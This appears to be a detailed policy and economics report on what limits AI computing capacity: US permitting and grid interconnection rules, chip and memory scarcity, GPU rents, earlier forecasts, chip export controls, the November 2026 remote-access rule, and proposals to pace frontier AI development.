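### Federal permits, land and emergency powers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including those that need more than 100 MW, and to offer them federal land. The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. If a gigawatt data center takes two years to build, none could be finished at these sites before mid-2027.

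The order does little for a project on private land that is waiting for a zoning decision. Anthropic considers state and local zoning especially burdensome, and recommended building on federal land partly to avoid it.

Emergency powers work much faster. In May 2025, just before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania were due to close, the Energy Department ordered them to stay open, and it later renewed the orders. Together they can supply about 2 GW. The orders add no new capacity, but they help data centers indirectly because, as CSIS explains, utilities must replace a closed plant before they can use new supply for new customers. CSIS doubted that the government would need such orders widely, because many owners were already postponing closures.

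### The federal regulator's orders

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider new rules for connecting large electricity users to the transmission system. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. This was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). The orders did not change any grid operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

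The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026)). Some regions had already acted. In January 2026, FERC approved a faster process for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, and in June it approved a more conditional form of service there (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026)).

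### PJM

PJM has plenty of proposed power plants, but its main problem is getting them connected in time. When it reopened its queue, it received 811 applications totaling 220 GW, compared with expected demand growth of 30 GW by 2030, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. If developers withdrew 72% of that capacity, the national withdrawal rate for requests since 2000, about 62 GW would remain, though some of it would count for less at peak demand.

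PJM's largest proposal, Fast Energization, would study power plants and large users together, and PJM projects that it would cut the studies from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. If the first studies started then and took a year, and construction took another 21 months, the first projects would open around the end of 2029.

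The plan could also backfire. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want quick connections, but the concern is reasonable because PJM might have to recalculate the results for power plants too if a large data center withdrew from a combined study.

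| PJM measure | Intended effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited track | Faster studies for up to 10 large power projects a year | FERC approved it in June |
| Interruptible service for data centers beside power plants | Connection before grid upgrades are finished | FERC set terms in June but required more filings |
| Cutting off large users that bring no new supply | Protection for other customers in a shortage | FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 |
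| One-time purchase of power capacity | Up to about 6.8 GW of extra supply | Bidding proposed for March 2027 |
| Fast Energization | One year of studies instead of two | Awaiting FERC's decision |

*FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the plan to cut off large users intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. According to RTO Insider, FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted PJM to be able to refuse large users until there was enough supply. These decisions help data centers connect sooner, but they leave other customers more exposed if power runs short.

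PJM hopes to cover its shortfall for the year starting June 2028 with a one-time purchase of capacity on contracts of up to 15 years. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). 6.8 GW would support about 4.5 GW of computing equipment after allowing for cooling and a 20% reserve.

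The purchase may be much smaller than planned. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the earlier forecasts included many projects that no one was going to build, PJM's power shortage was less severe than it looked. But utilities would also lower their forecasts if real projects were running late.

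### Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority. Its operator, ERCOT, lets a new power plant connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, as long as the plant reduces its output when lines are full. Projects get through ERCOT's queue faster than through any other American grid operator's, and Works in Progress credits this approach for much of that speed. Other operators offer something similar, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower option of guaranteed access, because only plants that have it can earn capacity payments.

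Texas also has a problem with speculative requests. By October 2025, data centers had asked ERCOT for 143.5 GW, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. Senate Bill 6, passed that year, requires users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Those that connect after 2025 must also accept being cut off in a grid emergency. The fee is tiny for a serious developer, so the disclosure rule probably does more to remove duplicate requests.

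### Moratoria, lawsuits and tariffs

Local governments can stop a project that federal agencies want to speed up. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year. The same month, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a development of up to 37 data centers in Prince William County.

Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data center projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Based on Bernstein's costs for a one-gigawatt site, that is about 1.6 GW if the total includes the computing equipment and about 5 GW if it doesn't. The United States was expected to add about 20 GW in 2026, so local opposition could noticeably slow growth, though some of the affected projects were only delayed or could move elsewhere.

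Rules that make data centers pay more can also reduce demand for grid connections. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023. In July 2025, state regulators approved terms that require large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, since a developer with customers would expect to use most of its power anyway. The rule may therefore have helped serious projects connect sooner. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that such rules are spreading.

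Import tariffs add little to the cost of a site. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on steel and aluminum to 50% and imposed the same rate on many copper products. Even a 50% tariff on all $3.2 billion of a gigawatt site's electrical equipment would raise the site's total cost by 4%. A tariff would do more harm if it led foreign manufacturers to sell scarce transformers to other countries first.

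### China and Ireland

China builds power ahead of demand. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the United States, and typically issues construction permits in three to six months, according to Anthropic. Despite its spare electricity, China does not have more compute than the United States, because its developers cannot get enough advanced chips.

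Ireland has made it harder to build new data centers. Data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, and its grid operator had largely stopped approving new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish regulator decided that large new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand. These restrictions limit how much compute Ireland can host, but companies can install the same chips elsewhere.

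### What faster approvals change while chips are scarce

Chips will probably limit the world's total AI compute through most of 2027, so faster permits will add little to it before then. They help companies that already have chips but lack a building or power connection for them. They mostly affect where new chips go. CSIS finds that data center investment is moving to states that make it easy to build power plants, and expects nine states to host 70% of American capacity by 2030.

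Faster approvals could matter much more by 2030, when the United States may need to power 70 GW of new computing equipment in a single year. Suppose that the amount it can power starts at 20 GW in 2026 and grows 25% a year. It would then reach

20 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 49 GW in 2030,

which is 21 GW short. If every project took a year less, the sites due to open in 2031 would open in 2030 instead:

20 × 1.25⁵ ≈ 61 GW.

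That would close more than half of the gap, provided manufacturers could also deliver the equipment a year earlier. But governments have to act well before the shortage appears. Anthropic estimates that a gigawatt site meant to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026.

### Household bills

PJM's capacity auction cost $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM serves about 67 million people, so the increase is about $190 per person, including costs that businesses may pass on. Data centers are the main source of new demand, though they don't account for the whole increase. If regulators connect data centers faster than they connect power plants, prices could rise further.

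One reply is that data centers can easily afford to pay for the power plants they need. PJM's proposed purchase has a maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day. A gigawatt of computing equipment needs about 1.5 GW of capacity, so the most it would cost is

$555 × 1,500 × 365 ≈ $300 million a year,

or 2–3% of what a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for.

Making sure that data centers pay is harder. PJM would charge electricity suppliers according to growth in their large customers' demand, but the states decide what each customer pays. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that PJM considers state protection for other customers essential to its plan. Households could also be left paying for the rest of a 15-year contract if an AI company closed its data center after five years. Minimum payments like Ohio's reduce this risk, especially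 if the developer has to post collateral. Even then, data centers could raise the price everyone pays in PJM's ordinary auctions.

### Pollution and local consent

Slow grid connections can make pollution worse near a data center. xAI's first Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. In June 2025 the NAACP said it intended to sue over their emissions. A faster connection would have let xAI rely on the turbines for less time. But grid power can pollute too, especially if it comes from coal plants that the government has kept open.

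On July 22, 2026, nearly 4,000 MW of data centers in northern Virginia unexpectedly disconnected from the grid and switched to their backup generators, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). Operators had to act quickly to rebalance the grid. PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

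Using federal land to avoid local zoning takes away a community's main way to refuse a project, while residents still have to live with the noise, water use and power lines. Supporters of federal action argue that AI benefits the whole country, so one county should not be able to block it. That argument is fairly weak while chips are the binding constraint, because a developer turned away by one county can usually take its chips to another. It will be stronger if power becomes scarce nationwide and few good sites are left. Even then, developers could offer towns tax revenue or cheaper electricity in return for consent, which would cost little compared with six months of lost rent.

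## What the disagreement turns on and what would settle it

Forecasters who name different bottlenecks are often answering different questions. Electricity can limit American computing, as CSIS says, while the world is short of chips. In 2024, Epoch AI named power as the tightest limit on the largest training run of 2030, then argued in December 2025 that power is less of a problem for the United States than people think. Both claims can be true, because one developer may struggle to get 6 GW for a single run even if the country has enough power overall.

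Growth rates cause similar confusion, because the largest training runs, one developer's total compute and the world's stock of compute have been growing at different speeds.

People also use the same word for different constraints. "Chips" can mean finished accelerators, logic wafers or memory, and "power" can mean power plants, grid connections or finished buildings. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that memory and packaging would limit chip production but that a wafer shortage was very unlikely. Summarizing this as "a chip shortage" would hide the prediction about wafers, which turned out to be wrong.

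One way to check whether the two forecasters really disagree is to ask both which input, if increased, would add the most compute in a given country and year. For the United States in 2028, their answers are incompatible. Patel's is chips, while Morgan Stanley's is power, because it expects about a third of the chips to have no power.

### Six questions of fact

The remaining disagreements depend on six questions, some of which have two useful indicators.

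| Question | Number to watch | One view | Evidence against it | Rival view | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI revenue grow? | Anthropic's revenue, quarterly | Revenue will pay for all the chips on offer | Growth under 10% a quarter while GPU rents fall | Money will run short by about 2028 | Growth over 19% a quarter through 2027 |
| | Interest on chip debt with no guarantor, at each new deal | Lenders will keep funding chips | Over 15%, or a failed deal | Lenders will pull back | 8.5% or less on larger deals |
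| How far will chip-equipment and memory makers expand? | EUV tools ASML ships in 2027, due in January 2028 | Tools will limit chip output by 2028–29 | Over 95 | ASML will keep up with demand | Under 80 |
| | DRAM contract prices, quarterly | Memory will stay scarce through 2027 | Falling prices and rising output by mid-2027 | The shortage will ease in 2027 | Rises of 10% or more a quarter in late 2027 |
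| How costly is power outside the grid queue? | US AI computing running on on-site power at the end of 2027 | Developers can buy their way around the grid | Under 9 GW | Power will leave many chips idle | Over 13 GW |
| | Idle chips and empty powered halls, irregular estimates | Chips are scarcer than power | Idle chips exceed two quarters' sales | Power is scarcer than chips | Powered halls wait over three months for chips |
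| Can one training run span several sites? | Largest run split between distant sites, irregular | Runs can draw on many sites | Developers shrink runs to fit one site | Runs must fit on one site | A leading model trained across distant sites with under 10% lost speed |
| How easily do inputs replace one another? | Compute per watt at the largest sites, yearly | Extra chips can make up for scarce power | Sites improve no faster than new chips do | Chips and power go in fixed proportions | Sites improve at least 10 points a year faster |
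| Do returns to more compute hold? | Compute used in the largest training run, yearly | More compute will keep paying off | Growth under threefold while developers' total compute quadruples | A lack of data will cut returns | Growth near fivefold through 2028 |

The thresholds are rough, and most come from asking what would have to happen for a forecast to come true. Anthropic's commitments, for example, average $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Compute took nearly 60% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that share it would need revenue of about $193 billion a year, and growth of 10% a quarter would get it there around the middle of the period:

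$68 billion × 1.10¹¹ ≈ $194 billion a year by mid-2029.

Revenue growing 19% a quarter would double every year, which is roughly how fast spending on AI would have to grow once the leading developers can no longer gain by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Slow revenue growth is evidence that spending is the constraint only if compute rents are also falling, because a shortage of compute slows revenue too.

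Some evidence suggests slower growth. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the compute shortage of early 2026 to essentially one use, software development. Phillips quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who says businesses can now get a lot of work done with fairly cheap models. If other uses don't grow as programming did, revenue could level off even as models improve.

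Debt without a guarantor is the better signal of lenders' confidence. Such debt will matter more if large cloud companies reach the limit of what they can guarantee, as SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* warns they could. A five-year loan at 15% costs about 26% more a year to repay than one at 5.75%, which would start to affect how many chips a company buys.

ASML plans for about 85 EUV tools in 2027, only slightly more than the 80 Patel expected, so the actual number would distinguish the two views only if it fell well outside that range. Chip shipments are another check. Parekh cites a June JPMorgan estimate that shipments will rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Growth would slow from 61% to 43%, and the average chip sold in 2027 would have to be 1.75 times as powerful as in 2026 for the total computing power sold each year to keep growing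 2.5-fold.

The on-site power thresholds come from Morgan Stanley's forecast, which already includes about 37 GW of on-site and nuclear power by 2028, enough to run roughly 30 GW of computing equipment. Reaching that level from about 3 GW at the end of 2026 means passing 9 GW at the end of 2027. Covering the remaining shortfall as well would take about 56 GW by 2028, and therefore 13 GW at the end of 2027.

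Nobody has published a leading model trained across many distant sites, but this is weak evidence that it can't work. It is harder than training at one site, and developers have had little reason to try it because single sites have nearly kept up. The record for compute at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power behind each leading run has grown about 3.6-fold a year, setting aside longer training times.

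The same records suggest that developers are not yet replacing power with chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Compute per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen by

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43,

or 43% a year, almost exactly as fast as the efficiency of leading chips (40%). If developers were running many more chips at reduced power, the sites would be improving faster than the chips. This is a rough comparison, since one site can hold the record for compute while another holds it for power.

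Growth of the largest training run will be a useful indicator only until about 2028. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed compute. If runs grow fivefold a year and the world's stock 2.6-fold, that share will reach 20% in a little over three years. After that, slower growth could simply mean that too little compute is left. Developers also publish little about the compute behind their newest models, so OpenAI's scores for predicting text are a helpful second source, if it keeps releasing them.

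### Idle chips with rising or falling rents

Some chips are always idle because they are in transit or waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that companies had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running and 4 million were idle, even with no shortage of power. If it takes two quarters, 8 million were idle.

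A larger stockpile could mean a lack of power or a lack of customers, and rents help to distinguish them. Suppose companies own 10 million GPUs, and running one costs 50 cents an hour, so no owner will rent one out for less. In both of these cases, 1 million GPUs sit idle:

| | Power is short | Demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that users want (millions) | 14 − hourly rent in dollars | 9.5 − hourly rent in dollars |
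| GPUs with power | 9 million | 10 million |
| Rent | $5.00 an hour | $0.50 an hour |
| GPUs running | 9 million | 9 million |
| Gain from powering 1 million more | 1 million more running | None |

If rents were $3 before, they have risen in the first case and fallen in the second. A government that saw only the idle chips might speed up grid connections in both cases, but faster connections would add compute only where power is short.

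Rents can also fall because builders are catching up. The stock of idle chips then shrinks as sites open, and a rise in rental deals also points to new supply. If idle chips accumulate and deals decline, weak demand is the likelier cause.

Amazon's stockpile of GPUs in autumn 2026 looks like the result of a power shortage. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August and another $3 billion each month after that. Amazon put some of the racks in warehouses because its sites lacked power. Rents for running GPUs were then well above cost, so Amazon was giving up valuable computing.

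However, the amount was small compared with the whole buildout. Even if Amazon had installed none of the $14 billion of racks it expected from August to November, the idle racks would have needed about 0.5 GW at Bernstein's rack prices, under 3% of the capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Amazon accepted the racks early to secure them, which would make little sense if chips were as easy to buy as TechSpot concludes.

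Amazon's stockpile weakens one argument that chips are scarcer than power, which is that TSMC's full order book suggests customers have room for their chips. That inference holds only if customers wait to order chips until they can install them. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they were delivered to a data center, but it now takes ownership earlier.

Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Parekh reports that an index of actual deals for the B300 was down 24% from mid-October. These falls, together with the reports of unsold servers, could be the start of a slump.

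SemiAnalysis blames new supply instead. For most of 2026, five-year contracts had absorbed nearly all new chips, so there were few shorter deals and their prices were distorted. Now Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 MW, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 GW. US export rules have also freed about 300 MW.

New supply is a more likely explanation for the fall in rents than weak demand, because SemiAnalysis found that rents fell as the number of deals rose. But the evidence covers one month and comes mainly from one research firm, and slowing spending by the heaviest AI users suggests that demand may be weakening too. If rents keep falling in early 2027 while unsold servers accumulate and deals become rare, weak demand will be the better explanation.

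Elon Musk says that only clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that lack fast networks have become cheaper, and that rents for large, well-connected clusters are still rising. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has a reason to say this. But if he is right, the average rent could fall while developers of the largest models still faced a shortage.

### Numbers that settle little

Many announced projects are never built, so announced gigawatts mostly reflect developers' ambitions. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) likewise calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment. Construction visible in satellite images is better evidence, though Epoch AI's tracker covers only about 44% of the world's AI compute.

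Grid connection requests have the same problem. A growing queue can mean more demand, more duplicate requests or slower processing. The amount of capacity that connects each year is more informative.

Executives contradict one another even about a single contract. In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that its lease with SpaceX would not continue past mid-2027. Musk then said that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted much more compute, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might give up a cluster of about 50,000 older H200s. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so both companies had an interest in how investors saw the deal. A signed renewal would be better evidence of demand than any of these remarks.

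Rental indexes are more reliable, but they can miss a sudden change. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index rejects implausibly large jumps and reuses a source's last price for a limited time if a new one is missing. These rules prevent errors from distorting the index, but they could delay the first signs of a real crash.

### How earlier forecasts did

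In 2024, researchers from BCG's think tank and the newsletter Exponential View studied whether generative AI would make computing power scarce or unaffordable. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* called such worries understandable, but the team's model did not support them, even assuming strong growth in demand. Exponential View's *Will genAI cause a compute crunch?* called them "not grounded in reality". But by early 2026, small cloud companies had no spare GPUs to rent. The forecast that computing power would remain available and affordable was more accurate for businesses that pay by the token, because token prices have fallen.

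The table compares this forecast with seven others, judging each by what had happened by early December 2026.

| Forecast | Expected limit | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Power, then chips, for one run in 2030 | Memory and N3 wafers ran short first worldwide | Too early to judge |
| BCG Henderson Institute and Exponential View, 2024 | No general shortage | GPU rents rose, token prices fell | Wrong for GPU renters |
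| Dean, April 2025 | Memory and packaging, but not wafers | Memory sold out, packaging eased, N3 ran short | Half right |
| Nesov, 2025 | Money, after 2028 | Revenue grew faster than Nesov expected | Too early to judge |
| Epoch AI on lead times, September 2025 | Longer projects would slow investment | Leading developers' spending grew three- to fourfold a year | No sign of it yet |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, September 2025 | Nothing decisive before 2030 | The world's stock grew 2.6-fold, against a forecast of 2.3-fold | Right so far |
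| Nadella, November 2025 | Powered buildings | True of Microsoft, but chips were scarcer worldwide | Right for one company |
| Epoch AI on US power, December 2025 | Power less of a limit than people think | Chips were scarcer, though Amazon stored some | Mostly right so far |

None of the eight identified N3 wafers as a constraint. The shortage was easy to miss. Dean reasoned that AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer capacity by 2027, leaving plenty to spare, but he did not foresee that nearly every chip designer would move to N3 at once.

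His forecast of total compute was much better. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. But he thought they would need only 15 GW, half of Epoch AI's estimate. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about total compute while misjudging both which input is scarce and how much power the compute will need.

Even simple trends have changed quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* found that their power needs had doubled every 13 months. In more recent records for single sites, compute has doubled every seven months and power every ten. Over two years, compute would grow 6.3-fold at the older rate and 10.8-fold at the newer one. Some of the difference may come from Epoch AI's switch from measuring computer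 clusters to measuring whole sites.

The shortage of early 2026 came partly from demand that models of supply could not capture. In his January blog post *The Coming AI Compute Crunch*, Alderson predicted a significant shortage after noticing how many software engineers had discovered coding agents over the holidays. Evans later attributed the shortage to the use of these agents. One correct prediction proves little, since people tend to forget the wrong ones.

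## What the binding constraint means for governing AI

Governments that want to slow AI development, or keep it from a rival, can restrict chips, electricity, data centers or money. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users, and because only a few companies make advanced chips.

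The chip supply chain is about as concentrated as it was, but Chinese companies now rent much of their compute abroad, so controlling who owns chips no longer controls who uses them. Countries are also short of different inputs, so the same restriction can have a large effect in one country and none in another.

### When a limit reduces compute

Limiting an input reduces compute immediately only if that input is the binding constraint, or if the limit is tight enough to make it one. Suppose a country has 700,000 chips and enough power to run 1 million, so chips are the binding constraint. Next year it will have 1.2 million chips and enough power to run 1.1 million, so power will be the binding constraint.

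| Limit, kept for both years | Chips running this year | Chips running next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 5% fewer chips | 665,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 20% fewer chips | 560,000 | 960,000 |
| 20% less power | 700,000 | 880,000 |
| 40% less power | 600,000 | 660,000 |

Cutting power by 20% has no effect on the country's compute this year but reduces it by 20% next year. Cutting chips by 5% reduces compute this year but not after that. A government should therefore choose what to limit based on which constraint will bind in the year the limit takes effect.

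The rule is too strict for a site that runs both old and new chips, because chips and power can both bind at once. In the earlier example of a site with 300,000 new chips, 1% fewer new chips would reduce the site's compute by 0.6%, and 1% less power would reduce it by 0.4%.

### Four points of control

| Input | Number of suppliers | Ease of observation | Ease of substitution | Speed of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
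| Chips | One maker of EUV tools, three of HBM | Good at the factory, poor after resale | Hard | New supply stops within months, but old chips keep working |
| Power | Many utilities and equipment makers | Good for large sites | Fairly easy | Minutes to disconnect a site, years to limit new supply |
| Data centers | Many builders | Good from satellites, but not for what the chips are doing | Fairly easy to build abroad | Immediate for a shutdown, about two years for a ban on new projects |
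| Finance | Many lenders, few large guarantors | Partial, through company filings | Easy for companies with large profits | Months to years |

Chips are the best place to limit growth, because a buyer who loses access to them has few alternatives. Data centers are better for inspecting or stopping work already under way, since ending chip sales would not remove the roughly 24 million H100-equivalents the world had by mid-2026.

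A country that restricts only its own data centers will lose some of them to other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. The United States ranked second, but a one-year delay there moved it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

### What chip export controls achieve

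The effect of withholding chips depends on what is scarce in each country. Suppose an exporter refuses to sell 100,000 chips to a rival, the rival finds no replacements, and chip factories keep producing.

| Scarce in the rival | Scarce in the exporter | Rival's running chips | Exporter's running chips | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips | −100,000 | +100,000 | No change |
| Chips | Power | −100,000 | No change | −100,000 |
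| Power | Chips | No change | +100,000 | +100,000 |

China and the United States were mostly in the first row in 2026. China had spare electricity but too few chips, so nearly every chip it could not buy meant less compute. The Chinese developer Moonshot paused new subscriptions as it neared its server limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8–4.8 million). The 2.8 million figure is roughly an eighth of the world's total.

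China can run less efficient chips on its spare power, but it makes few of them. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

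If the United States runs short of powered sites around 2028, it will move to the second row. Export controls would still hold China back, but American companies could not immediately use the chips withheld from China. Nvidia would lose sales in China without gaining as many at home, and would probably lobby harder to export. Countries with spare power, such as the Gulf states, would also become more attractive customers.

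One American rule already ties chip exports to domestic supply. Since January 2026, the government has reviewed license applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exported chips may have at most half the total computing power of those shipped to American customers (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). At that limit, China would receive a third of the computing power shipped to the two countries.

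The certificate can mislead if it counts only finished chips, because an exporter may have plenty of H200s while memory is scarce. The HBM in two H200s would be about enough for one B300, so making H200s for China can still reduce the domestic supply of newer chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could get around limits on chip imports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

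A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, describes its purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The rule has two main parts:

- Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips for a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power.
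- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from the second part if the exporter files monthly reports, and the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits, this gives

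1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Those chips need only about 1 MW, so nearly any serious AI site exceeds the limit. The rule counts linked data centers together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of them. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

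The early evidence suggests that the rule will hurt Chinese developers, but most of it is forecasts. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for a new flagship model. The rule took effect too late to explain that delay, which one source blamed partly on American companies' efforts to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. The same source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

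Some of the compute is already moving to other customers. Asian data centers that had expected Chinese tenants are offering their capacity to American buyers, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026). The rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The decline began in October, before the government published the rule, so the rule can explain only part of it. Nvidia also told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026).

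This rule helps American companies more than an ordinary export ban would, because it frees chips that already have buildings and electricity, whereas the chips a ban leaves them with still need a site. The rule therefore helps them even when they are short of power, provided they are willing to run their work in Asia.

### How scarcity could help a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

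Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in September: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the most advanced models. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants to keep export controls.

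Parekh reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Most of these measures restrict how developers use compute rather than how much they can buy. A shortage could still make them easier to accept. If customers want more compute than a developer can supply, the developer can serve them with chips that it would otherwise have used for training. At the March 2026 rent, six weeks of a gigawatt's capacity is worth

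$10–13 billion × 6/52 ≈ $1.2–1.5 billion.

A developer with idle capacity would get much less from the switch. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the related proposal that companies could be required to use all their compute to run models during a temporary pause.

Scarcity also makes breaking an agreement slower. A company that wanted to secretly double its compute would have to wait for chips like everyone else. Inspectors could compare chipmakers' shipments with what each company had installed, and a large gap would show that chips were missing.

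Even a small gap in the chip count could matter, though. If inspectors missed 1% of the world's mid-2026 stock, or 240,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in six months at 40% of peak speed. That is six times the compute used to train Grok 4. Counting chips also doesn't show whether a company is using them to train models or to serve customers. Embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the key step for verification, could check this directly.

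China's chip shortage may make an American slowdown less risky for the United States. If export controls delay Chinese models by six months, American developers can spend some of that time on safety without losing their lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. But the same controls give China a reason to distrust a joint agreement, since China would be promising to slow down while the United States withheld chips, China's most important input.

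### Stockpiles and better algorithms

A freeze on chip sales would still let developers train much larger models. Recent frontier runs have each used about 2.5% of the world's compute. A company that controlled 10% could make its next run four times as large by using all the chips it already has.

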